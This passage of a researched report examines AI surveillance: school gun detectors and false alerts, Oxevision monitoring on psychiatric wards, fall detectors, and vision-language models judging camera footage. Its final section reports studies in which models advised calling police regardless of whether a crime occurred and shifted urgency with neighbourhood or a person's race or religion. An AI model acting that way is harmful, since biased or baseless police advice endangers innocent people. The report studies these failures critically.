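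This answers a narrower question than the one Davis asked. Software that does not consider race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alert rates across groups of students, and the reported reasons for the inspector general's finding include no such comparison. The finding also concerns the software, so it does not establish why a person made a phone call.

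The Public Justice Center attributes the bias mainly to how adults react. It cites state data showing that Black students are 39 per cent of the district's pupils but receive 62 per cent of its suspensions. These figures cover school discipline in general and can't show what the principal was thinking. They are still a reason for the district to record which students its alerts involve, because false alerts could add to a burden that already falls more heavily on Black students.

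### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board and individual school and police officials. They allege unlawful stops and searches, negligence and false imprisonment. In the complaint, they accuse school officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

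The students describe the stop in more detail than the district does. In their account, reported in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. Officers allegedly handcuffed and searched all four students, although the alert concerned only Allen. After the search, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away because "that would have been a real problem".

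If the first remark is accurate, at least one officer knew by the end of the search that the call had come from the detection system. Whether anyone knew this beforehand matters, because an officer who expects a possible software error may approach four teenagers differently from one who expects a gunman. The students also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. These remain allegations, although the broad order of events matches the district's timeline.

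The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### What a verified alert is worth

The students also allege that more than 99 per cent of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. They cite the inspector general, who made the narrower finding that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. As Matthews points out, some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so it would be wrong to treat them all as false alerts.

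The figure does show how little Omnilert's own verification establishes. The company's staff filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged. Of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district, and fewer than four justified a call to the police. That is a lot of useful filtering, but a "verified" alert that reached the central office still had less than a one in 100 chance of requiring police.

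The students allege that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90 per cent probability of showing a firearm. Such a number could easily mislead someone who sees it. If the software's scores were true probabilities, nine out of ten images with that score would show real guns. Since a real gun in a school would nearly always require police, that could be true in Baltimore County only if roughly one forwarded alert in 100, or fewer, scored 90 per cent. The score probably measures how closely a picture resembles the software's examples of guns, with little adjustment for how rarely students carry them.

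The inspector general counted thousands of alerts to staff since 2023. If that means at least 2,000 over two years, the central office had to judge about 19 a week, nearly all of which needed no police. Each school would have produced about six a year. A principal would see too few alerts to get much practice dismissing them, while the central office would see enough to learn what a typical mistake looks like. This is another reason to leave the judgement to the central office, though people who dismiss 19 alerts a week may come to expect the next one to be a false alarm.

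Omnilert's staff can forward doubtful pictures because somebody in the district will look again. In Oviedo, there was no such second check after ZeroEyes's reviewer forwarded the picture of the clarinet, and police were soon at the school. If ZeroEyes's reviewers were as lenient as Omnilert's, more than 99 of every 100 dispatches would be unnecessary. There is no evidence that they are, but ZeroEyes has made other such mistakes. In 2023, a high school in Clute, Texas, locked down after the company wrongly reported a person with a rifle.

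At both Kenwood and Oviedo, the company's reviewer approved a mistaken alert from the software. In Oviedo, the correction came after an officer had started searching classrooms, but it came from the dispatchers directing the officer and ended the search for a gunman. At Kenwood, the correction came before anybody had called the police, but it never reached the officers who drew their guns.

Better software or a stricter company reviewer might have prevented both incidents. But at Kenwood, people who could summon an armed response also did not have to obey the cancellation, or even know about it. Neither change would fix that, because even a detector ten times as accurate would raise some false alerts, and somebody would still need to call off the response.

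### Whether the systems worked as intended

Omnilert, like ZeroEyes, maintains that its system worked as it should, because the software detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The school district initially agreed. This is a fair description of the first two minutes at Kenwood. But Omnilert's service also includes the staff who verified the image and the notifications in which the principal overlooked the cancellation. The inspector general found that the design of the alerts could contribute to that mistake.

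David Riedman, who founded a database of American school shootings, told the Post that these are "unproven technologies that are marketed as providing a lot of certainty". Riedman worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023 until the company ended his job, which may have influenced his criticism, but the evidence from Baltimore County supports his point about certainty. If the district had understood that fewer than one in 100 verified alerts would need police, it might not have sent the alerts to every principal's phone.

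In WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, Oviedo parent Kylee Ciullo argued that ZeroEyes had done its job, given that the student was in military dress. She complained that the school had not told families about the costume, so people were joking that a tuba would bring everything to a halt.

Both school systems also asked students to help prevent the software's errors. The Oviedo principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the student told police they hadn't realized they were holding the clarinet that way. Baltimore County's spokesperson said the district had warned students not to bring weapon lookalikes to school. Banning toy guns is reasonable, but no student could have known that a clarinet or a bag of crisps would count as a lookalike. To avoid such errors, students would have to think constantly about how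 their hands look on camera. Allen told the Banner he planned to stay indoors after practice from then on.

### Guns that the cameras miss

Omnilert also made the software that missed the gun in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued the company and the firm responsible for installing and maintaining the system. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, distance, lighting and visibility limit what the software can detect. No court has ruled on these claims.

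Omnilert faces lawsuits over both a false alert and a missed gun. Changing the detection threshold wouldn't fix both problems. A lower threshold would flag more harmless objects, such as crisp packets, and might have made no difference at Antioch, where the gunman was reportedly too far from the cameras. More cameras might have helped there, but they would also give the software more images to analyze, so a district that adds them should expect more false alerts and more work for its reviewers.

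Even perfect camera coverage would miss hidden weapons. If a student takes a gun from a bag and fires at once, reviewers have almost no time to act. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a detector meant to find weapons earlier, as students came through the door, but TechSpot reported that the trial ended with the school switching it off.

The Hempfield system, Wi-AI, looks for weapons using Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, placed small sensors near the entrances to measure how people and the things they carry disturb the signals. Software then looked for patterns associated with weapons and could alert staff by text, by email or on a dashboard. It had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, which students carry every day.

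The school had hoped Wi-AI would reach 95 per cent accuracy, and might then have made it the main security system. "It's not near 95%," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station. Even 95 per cent would have been too low for that role. If 1,000 unarmed students walked in each morning and the system was wrong about 5 per cent of them, staff would have 50 students to search before the first lesson. A single accuracy figure is also a poor target, because a device that never gave an alert would be right about almost every student but find no guns.

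CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. This is a weak excuse for the technology, which has to work in school entrances full of moving teenagers and metal bottles. It is a better defence of the trial, because Hempfield found the problem before relying on the detector, kept its walk-through weapons detector in use and will get its money back. However, the system kept collecting training data about the students once they were inside the building.

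### Real guns and missing tests

These systems do sometimes find real guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detection system in one school district identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes told the Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons over three years, with customers in 48 states. Baltimore County officials showed county councilman Julian Jones examples in which they said Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but the district's statement does not describe any of them.

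A count of successful detections leaves out the guns the cameras missed. A company learns of a missed gun only if someone later finds it or fires it, so its records will tend to overstate the detector's sensitivity. The count also doesn't show how many of the detected weapons posed a threat, or whether staff would have found them anyway.

None of these figures comes from an independent accuracy test. The inspector general's count is the most useful because it comes from outside the company and covers two years of ordinary use. However, it measures what staff did with the alerts and does not include guns that triggered no alert.

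A proper test would need someone other than the vendor to carry weapons and everyday objects past a school's own cameras, at different distances and in different light, and to publish both the missed guns and the false alerts. The people carrying them should vary in skin tone, which would help answer Davis's question. The test should also include cancellations. After warning the police that no real response is needed, a district could stage an alert after hours, cancel it, and see whether anyone still tries to call the precinct. Such a drill would cost little compared with the $560,000 a year that Baltimore County sets aside for Omnilert's monitoring service, and the district has time to run one before its current contract ends in 2027.

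## Room monitoring in psychiatric wards and care homes

At Kenwood High School, the danger came from the people an alert had summoned, but in a hospital bedroom the danger is more often that nobody comes. Software that watches bedrooms is meant to protect the person on camera, and a nurse usually responds to an alert by going to the room. One needless visit does little harm, while a missed emergency can kill within minutes, so weak evidence is enough to justify a check. It is harder to make sure that staff respond to alerts and keep visiting when there are none.

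### How Oxevision works

The main system of this kind in England is Oxevision, from Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric wards, have used it, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

Software estimates two vital signs from the video of an infrared-sensitive camera on the bedroom wall. BBC News' *Mental health inquiry evidence prompts 'refocus'* explains that it finds the pulse from "micro-blushes", changes in the skin too faint for the eye to see, and the breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. Both methods look for a small, regular change in the picture, which the patient's movements can easily obscure.

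Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, reviewed 45 papers on the system for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of mental health patients in Essex. They found that the system's readings can match those taken by ward staff, but only if the patient keeps still and the camera has several usable points on the body. A reading may therefore be missing only because the patient has rolled over. The finding holds for a specific range of skin tones, and tattoos can also interfere with the readings.

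The software also tracks where patients are and what they are doing. Each hospital can choose which events raise an alert, such as a patient entering the bathroom or standing in the camera's blind spot, according to Bindmans, a law firm that represents campaigners against the system. Staff who respond can watch up to 15 seconds of blurred video, as Griffiths and colleagues describe in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (2024). The video is clear when staff take a pulse or breathing reading.

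Oxevision is at level 2 on the scale of authority because it can only alert someone, who then has to decide whether to go to the room. If nobody responds, the system does nothing more. If staff mute the alerts, they in effect move the system down to level 1, where it only records.

Many alerts will be irrelevant, because going to the bathroom is nearly always harmless. Suppose a ward has 20 patients who each use the bathroom six times a day. Alerting staff to every visit would produce 43,800 alerts a year. If five of those visits were emergencies, about one alert in 8,800 would matter. Checking on a patient 8,800 times to prevent one death might still be worthwhile, but staff would have to make 120 checks a day while looking after other patients. The ward could delay the alert until a patient had been in the bathroom for some minutes. That would remove most of the needless alerts, but help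 might arrive too late for a patient in danger.

### What a check in person adds

Psychiatric staff already check on patients at set intervals. In high-secure hospitals, they mostly do these checks, called observations, through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, according to Dewa and colleagues in *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*. Staff can miss an emergency between checks, and night checks can keep patients awake, which the paper links to agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour. A camera that lets staff confirm someone is breathing without opening the door could therefore do some good.

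But a check is also meant to show how a patient is doing, and a normal pulse is little guide to whether someone feels suicidal. Jill Archibald, a consultant mental health nurse, told the Lampard Inquiry that observation only shows where somebody was at a given time, while engagement "tells us how somebody is". By engagement, she meant things like comforting a distressed patient or helping someone who has stopped eating.

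The *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* of RDaSH, an NHS trust, states that the technology supports in-person observation and does not replace it. Whether wards keep to such a rule depends partly on why they bought the system.

### Studies with links to the company

Most of the evidence in Oxevision's favour comes from studies in which its maker was involved. Donnelly and Christodoulou described the main ones to the inquiry.

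| Subject | Design and sample | Reported result | Company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | One men's intensive care ward, 12 bedrooms, 31 patients, 12 months before and 12 after | Fewer assaults and less emergency sedation; no significant fall in bedroom assaults | Employed two of the authors and helped with the data |
| Self-harm | One women's and one men's ward, with comparison wards | 44 per cent less self-harm in bedrooms, relative to the comparison wards | Employees took part |
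| Five safety measures | Pooled before-and-after records from six trusts | A "promising association" with fewer incidents | Employed some authors of the original version |
| Costs on adult acute and older adult wards | Economic model | Likely savings | Funded the work |
| Costs on intensive care wards | Economic model using one before-and-after study | About £72,000 saved per ward per year | Funded the work |

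The evidence on self-harm is weaker than the 44 per cent figure suggests. Self-harm fell by 22 per cent on the wards with cameras, which was not statistically significant. The 44 per cent figure also reflects a rise on the comparison wards, which the two figures imply was roughly 40 per cent. Nobody has explained that rise. If self-harm would have risen as much on the camera wards without cameras, 44 per cent is the right figure. But with so few wards, a handful of patients could have caused the rise by chance, and the researchers did not choose at random which wards got cameras.

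A journal retracted the 2023 version of the pooled study because the authors had listed their jobs at Oxehealth under their affiliations but not as a conflict of interest. Peer reviewers did not see the affiliations, so they could not have known about the jobs. The first author disagreed with the retraction, and an extended version appeared in 2026. It assumes that the system has the same underlying effect everywhere, which Christodoulou called a relatively strong and untested assumption. According to a critique listed on the website of the campaign group Stop Oxevision, four of the five safety measures showed no significant association.

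In the cost models, nearly all the savings come from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a single patient. The model for acute wards assumed a 20 per cent cut in those hours, but the data were compatible with anything from a 36 per cent cut to a 13 per cent increase. The model for intensive care wards assumed a 7 per cent cut, but the data were compatible with a 41 per cent increase. Without the assumed cut, the yearly saving on an intensive care ward drops from £72,000 to £1,140.

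A trust that buys Oxevision to save money needs staff to spend less time watching patients in person, although its policy may forbid using the system to replace staff. These aims do not always conflict. Donnelly pointed out that a patient might benefit from sleeping through the night without interruption. But another might feel abandoned, and a cost model that counts every hour cut from in-person observation as a saving treats both cases the same.

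A journal retracted another economic study on 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians gave evidence. Its editors said the authors had not adequately justified some of their assumptions and had lacked access to clinical data from all five studies behind the model. The paper had disclosed that the maker was jointly involved in the decision to publish it. All the authors agreed to the retraction.

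Company funding doesn't make a result false, and drug companies routinely pay for trials of their own products. But Donnelly explained that good drug trials protect against bias by fixing the analysis in advance or by hiding from the analyst which group received the treatment. A small study that compares a ward with its own past has little such protection, and a new manager or a different mix of patients could account for the change.

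### What independent reviews found

Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology in mental health settings and did not find enough evidence that it improved safety or reduced costs. Nine of the studies concerned Oxevision. Eight of those reported conflicts of interest, and the reviewers rated all eight as low quality. They rated the ninth, which had no conflict, highly. It examined how staff and patients in a high-secure hospital experienced the system, so it cannot show whether the cameras prevented harm.

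*Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units*, a second review, reached a similar view. The research firm SQW carried it out for the health regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), and it appeared in August 2025. Christodoulou told the inquiry that SQW rated some of the studies as moderate or low quality, and agreed that SQW had noted how much of the evidence came from organisations with an interest in the technology or from campaigners against it.

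Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the research gives "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision on psychiatric wards. They thought the system might contribute to some improvements in safety, but could not say how large these were or whether the cameras caused them.

No one has run a randomised trial of Oxevision in these wards. Fiona Scolding, the company's barrister, asked whether it would be ethical to deny some patients a useful treatment. Donnelly replied that this would be a serious concern if there were compelling evidence of a benefit, but that the case is different while the benefit is uncertain. A trial could randomly assign whole wards to have the system or go without it. Some patients would be too unwell to consent, which would make a trial difficult but is also a reason for caution about installing the cameras without one.

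### Alerts that nobody answered

The inquiry is also examining what happened to individual patients. Bereaved families and their lawyers have made some of the most serious claims about Oxevision, and the inquiry had not ruled on them when it returned to the subject in October 2026.

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died after an incident on a unit run by Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. BBC News' *Mental health failings cited in NHS 10-year plan* reports an inquest jury's conclusion that "poorly administered observations" contributed to her death. The trust apologised to her family. Nina Ali, a solicitor whose firm represents the family, says staff muted Oxevision alerts and left Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes. The jury's words support the broader criticism that staff did not check on her properly, but they do not mention the alerts.

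Sophie Alderman, 27, died by suicide at Rochford Hospital in August 2022 in a room with Oxevision. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and added to her daughter's paranoia. Smith has also said that the alert function failed her daughter when it mattered most, and that no family should have to wonder whether someone died believing an alert would bring help when nobody had answered it.

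Ali says there has been "case after case" in which staff ignored, misunderstood or muted alerts, or relied heavily on a system sold as an aid. In the same BBC report, the inquiry's lead lawyer, Nicholas Griffin, said coroners had issued or were expected to issue reports on preventing future deaths after further cases in 2024 and 2025. Griffin said these highlighted systemic problems in Essex, a broader complaint than one about a single product.

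If the families are right, better detection would not have helped, because the software had already raised the alert. Fire alarms that use a positive alarm sequence sound the general alarm if staff do nothing. A ward could similarly pass an unanswered alert to a second nurse, and require someone to visit the room before the alert could be closed. This would work only if staff could keep up with the alerts and a second nurse was free.

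The company bases its case on incidents in which staff did respond. Laura Cozens, its head of patient safety, told the inquiry in October 2025 that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in which patients might otherwise have come to serious harm. Like ZeroEyes's count of detected guns, this figure leaves out emergencies that raised no alert and alerts that nobody answered. It also cannot show how many of those patients a nurse on a normal round would have reached in time.

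According to BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*, Zephan Trent, an executive director of the Essex trust, accepted that staff could misuse the system but said that training had improved and that the trust now actively sought patients' consent.

### Consent, privacy and distress

The CQC's *Brief guide* for its inspectors records that some people with experience of these wards regard the technology as unauthorised and unjustifiable surveillance. They object to a camera in the only fairly private space patients have, and many patients cannot leave. The 15-second viewing limit restricts what staff may watch, but it does not address the objection to having a camera there at all. When Griffin asked Cozens whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, Cozens replied, "Possibly, yes." Cozens also said the platform might not suit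 everyone.

Patients can consent only if they know what they are agreeing to. Brenda Campbell, the barrister for Stop Oxevision and three bereaved families, told the inquiry that hospitals had relied on posters to explain the system, and that its promoters had called the camera an "optical sensor". That term is accurate, but a frightened patient could easily read it without realising that the device can film. Campbell's colleagues at Bindmans have asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, to investigate whether the system handles patients' data lawfully.

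The camera can also make some patients more unwell. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* (2026), Dewa and colleagues acknowledge that patients in their study described paranoia and anxiety. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports that some patients elsewhere chose to sleep in a bathroom or corridor instead of their own room. These patients left the bed, where the camera could best read their breathing, so the distress can defeat the purpose of the monitoring. Sears (2026), in *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care*, reports research in which both patients and nurses feared that video monitoring would damage trust and replace human care.

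### The national guidance and what followed

NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* on 7 February 2025. Under its eight principles, which apply to all NHS-funded services, clinicians should consider whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive way to care for a patient. Many of these products have several uses, so NHS England also tells providers to define the intended use when they buy one. That could stop a hospital that installs cameras to measure breathing at night from later using them to reduce its rounds.

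The guidance leaves the decision to each provider. The health minister Stephen Kinnock said in an answer published by Parallel Parliament (2025) that NHS England had commissioned the review by Griffiths and colleagues before the guidance came out. NHS England therefore knew how weak the evidence was. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, said the principles were vague and did not oblige trusts to do anything. The charity Rethink Mental Illness asked for a pause until trusts could show that they were following the principles.

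In Essex, one patient's complaint seems to have changed practice more than the guidance did. In March 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate the patient, Miss B, for failings in its use of Oxevision in her care, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). The trust then considered a pause but continued with new controls. Oxevision now stays off unless a patient gives informed consent. A 2025 audit of the trust's earlier consent process had given only "limited assurance".

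This policy also gives the ward a reason to keep up its rounds, because staff cannot rely on alerts for the whole ward if some patients have refused the camera. But the patients at greatest risk may be among those who refuse. Refusals also weaken the financial case, since the cost models did not allow for them and a trust may have to pay the same licence fee however many rooms use the system.

On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, as EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reported. The chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make early recommendations about anything that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). Her final report is not due until mid-2028.

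### Falls at night

In care homes for older people, falls are often the most important events to detect at night. Cameras, radar and microphones can all be used to detect them, and all raise the same question about rounds. Falls were one of five safety measures in the pooled study of Oxevision in six trusts. Wright and Singh focused on falls in two hospital wards for people with dementia, comparing the 12 months before installation with the 22 months after it. They reported fewer falls in bedrooms at night, fewer falls of moderate severity and fewer trips to accident and emergency.

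Wright and Singh's study had no comparison group and took place in one hospital, so Donnelly and Christodoulou treated it as an early signal. Hours of enhanced observation also fell by 71 per cent, but the hospital had changed its policy during the study, and the researchers did not analyse that result further. The findings described to the inquiry did not include a rate of false alerts, which a care home would need to plan its night staffing.

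A fall detector can shorten the time a resident spends on the floor. It cannot prevent the fall, although an alert when someone gets out of bed might. How much time the detector saves depends on whether staff keep making their regular rounds.

Suppose a care home has 40 residents, each of whom falls once a year at night and cannot get up or call for help. The detector catches 90 per cent of falls and gives one false alert per resident every ten nights. Staff would then receive 36 true alerts and 1,460 false ones a year, a precision of about 2.4 per cent. The false alerts would cause only four needless visits a night. Few people would dispute that leaving someone on the floor is at least 41 times as bad as looking in for no reason, which is enough to make each visit worthwhile.

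Suppose also that staff reach a resident five minutes after a true alert, and that anyone the detector misses waits until the next round, or until morning if there are no rounds.

| Arrangement | Routine room checks per night | Total time residents spend on the floor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rounds, no detector | 320 | 20 hours |
| Detector and hourly rounds | 320 | 5 hours |
| Detector and a round every two hours | 160 | 7 hours |
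| Detector, no rounds | 0 | 19 hours |

A home that bought the detector and stopped its rounds would gain almost nothing by this measure. Most residents would get help much sooner, but the four whose falls the detector missed would lie on the floor for four hours on average. If the misses had a common cause, such as a bed in a blind spot, they could all happen to the same person. Halving the rounds instead would keep most of the benefit and let residents sleep better.

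These figures assume that staff answer every alert, which the Essex families say did not happen. They also cover only falls. A carer on a round may notice that a resident is thirsty, in pain or frightened, and a fall detector would report none of these.

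## Language models that judge camera footage

Gun detectors, fall detectors and smoke alarms are built to detect specific events, but cameras also record events that no detector was built for. Suppose a corridor camera films one person carrying another out of a flat at two in the morning. This could be a parent with a sleeping child, a friend taking a drunk guest home, a neighbour rescuing someone from a gas leak, or an abduction. Some AI models can now describe such a scene and recommend whether to call the police.

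### One event, three kinds of detector

A *fixed-list detector* learns a set of categories, such as "gun" or "person on the floor", from labelled pictures. If it has no category for one person carrying another, it will probably report nothing, or it might use a category it does have, such as a fall, because one of the two bodies is horizontal. Its maker can add a category for carrying, but someone has to think of it first.

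An *anomaly detector* learns what a camera normally records and flags whatever looks different, so it needs no list of dangerous events. Rashidi (2026) built a simple one in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*. The software converts each frame of ordinary footage into a string of numbers that summarises its appearance. It then compares every new frame with the five most similar ordinary ones, and the less alike they are, the higher the new frame's anomaly score. The corridor scene would probably score high, but so would a harmless unusual event, such as two people delivering a mattress.

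Rashidi tested the detector on four public collections of footage, in which the "abnormal" events include people running and cyclists on a walkway. The main measure was the chance that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. The average was 0.70 when the detector had learned from the same collection and 0.50 when it had learned from a different one. A detector that works in one corridor may therefore do no better than guessing in another until it has learned what is normal there.

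Even with the right collection, the detector typically had to flag about 26,400 harmless frames an hour, out of 36,000, to catch 90 per cent of the abnormal ones. A finished product would merge these into fewer alerts, and Rashidi deliberately chose a simple method that specialised software can outperform. But better software would not remove Rashidi's other objection, that unusual events, such as the mattress delivery at two in the morning, are not necessarily dangerous.

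A *vision-language model* takes pictures and a written question and produces a written answer. Because it has learned from huge numbers of pictures and texts, it can describe combinations that no designer listed, such as one person carrying another. Judging what is happening is harder than describing it.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models. Each model described a clip, and a second program then scored how strongly the description implied each label on a list. An operator can add a new kind of event by typing a new label. On clips that showed either a fight or ordinary activity, the models were right 82 to 86 per cent of the time, with false alert rates from 8.5 to 24.5 per cent. Blurring faces to protect privacy raised the false alert rate for all four models.

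This method still needs a list. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, could do without one by asking it whether a short clip showed anything abnormal. The model nearly always answered no. With one typical prompt, it caught 4.7 per cent of the abnormal one-second clips in one collection. Adding the names of the events to look for raised this to 39.6 per cent, which weakens the main case for using such a model to catch events nobody has foreseen. A larger model might need less help, and a longer clip would show more of what led up to the scene.

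### Advice to call the police

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) reports an early experiment with 928 videos from 2019 that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras had shared on a neighbourhood app. Human annotators judged that 39 per cent of the videos showed a theft or a break-in. The others showed people who waited at the door, left or talked to the resident. The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are all now obsolete, and asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called.

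The models rarely reported seeing a crime, but they advised calling the police much more often. Gemini never reported one, GPT-4 did in 0.5 per cent of its answers and Claude did in 12.3 per cent.

| Model | Advised calling police, no crime | Advised calling police, crime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 35.3% in mostly white areas, 42.4% elsewhere |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.5% | About 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.0% | About 47% |

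The GPT-4 figures leave out its refusals, which made up about 80 per cent of its responses to the police question. The approximate figures for Gemini and Claude are derived from the study's counts of answers.

The researchers call it "norm inconsistency" when a model reports no crime but still recommends calling the police. The term is a little harsh, because a person can think a crime unlikely and still be right to call if the possible harm is large enough. The more serious problem is that the models' advice depended so little on whether there was a crime. If one visitor in 100 were committing a crime, the chance that a particular visitor was doing so would be about 1.1 per cent when Claude advised calling the police, and about 3 per cent when GPT-4 did.

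The models' answers also differed. Claude's and GPT-4's fell into different categories (yes, no or ambiguous) for 77 per cent of the videos, Claude's and Gemini's for 65 per cent, and Gemini's and GPT-4's for 30 per cent. If these models had been in use, a visitor's chance of encountering the police would have depended heavily on which company's model the homeowner had bought.

The researchers did not tell the models where the videos came from. After adjusting for the activity, the time of day and other factors, they found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents. They found no such bias against visitors with darker skin. In the unadjusted figures, however, each model recommended calling the police about equally often in mostly white neighbourhoods and elsewhere when there was no crime. When there was a crime, Gemini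 recommended it more often in mostly white neighbourhoods (65 per cent, against 52 per cent elsewhere). All three models were also more likely to recommend calling the police at night, which would put the people in the corridor at a disadvantage whatever they were doing.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models. A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still uses one of the experiment's GPT-4 answers as an example. The nearest follow-up uses text instead of video. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts of invented emergency calls to rate on a five-level urgency scale. Each call had two versions that differed only in a detail about someone's religious appearance, gender or race.

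That detail shifted the ranking by an average of 0.207 levels when the call was ambiguous, compared with 0.015 levels when it described violence in progress. The shift did not always follow stereotypes. On average, the models treated an abandoned bag in a subway station as more urgent if the person who left it appeared to be Muslim, but treated a caller's report of being followed home as less urgent if the follower was a Black man. The corridor scene is ambiguous in much the same way as these calls, so details of the two people's appearance could easily affect a model's advice.

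### Scores on ambiguous clips

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), built with help from the home camera maker Wyze, is a test closer to daily use. It contains 1,203 home camera clips from public sources such as YouTube, labelled as normal, abnormal or ambiguous. When the researchers asked only whether a clip was abnormal, five commercial models were right 57 to 71 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved the best result, 79 per cent, when the researchers had it apply a set of rules, make a judgement and then review it.

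Just over half of the clips counted as abnormal, far more than in an ordinary home. The published scores imply that the best system flagged about a quarter of the normal clips. At that rate, a home whose cameras record 20 harmless clips a day would get about five false alerts.

Ninety-one clips were labelled ambiguous because the annotators knew too little about the situation to agree. GPT-4o mini scored highest on these, at 81 per cent, while the other four models scored between 51 and 60 per cent with the same procedure. But the benchmark counts every ambiguous clip as abnormal, so a model that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. GPT-4o mini also had the lowest precision of the five on the whole collection, at 68 per cent, so its high score on the ambiguous clips probably comes more from flagging clips often than from judging difficult ones well.

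*CueBench* (2025) tests a model's use of context more fairly, because it includes events that are normal or abnormal depending on the surroundings. For example, crossing a road is normal on a zebra crossing with a green light but abnormal for a jaywalker. A model that flags everything would do badly on the normal versions.

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could warn of an accident in time while watching a clip unfold. The warning had to come after the first visible sign of danger and at least a second before any harm. No model gave a first warning at the right time and for the right reason in more than 20 per cent of the dangerous clips. Models that caught more dangers tended to give more false warnings. On 95 harmless home clips, GPT-5.4 gave a false warning in 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 18.9 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 57.9 per cent.

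The researchers conclude that the models were reacting to activity in general, without assessing whether it would lead to harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the opposite fault in the study by Yao and colleagues, labeling almost everything normal. The tests differ, but together they suggest that each model has its own alert threshold, which nobody in the building has chosen. Replacing one model with a newer one could therefore multiply a building's false alerts or missed events, even if the newer model is better on average.

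### Visual mistakes in current models

All of those models have stronger successors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and on average the same five models would answer all four correctly four times in a row 86 per cent of the time. A camera system needs this consistency because it sends a model much the same question all day.

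About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual errors, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning did little to correct these errors, so a model may reason well about a scene it has misperceived. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

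These figures probably overstate how often the models would fail on ordinary pictures, because the researchers kept only questions that had defeated at least one earlier model. Individual volunteers were right 91 per cent of the time on the final set's original questions, from which the researchers later wrote variants. *HumanVQA* (2026), another comparison of people and models on questions about images, found 28 questions that people got right and Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong, and at least 32 that Gemini got right and people got wrong. On this evidence, a guard looking at the same still picture would not necessarily do better than a good model, although the guard could also go and check in person.

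A second model is a weaker check than it may seem, because two models can make the same mistake. In one of the groups Kelly and colleagues tested, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a question about spatial relationships.

### Gemini in the home

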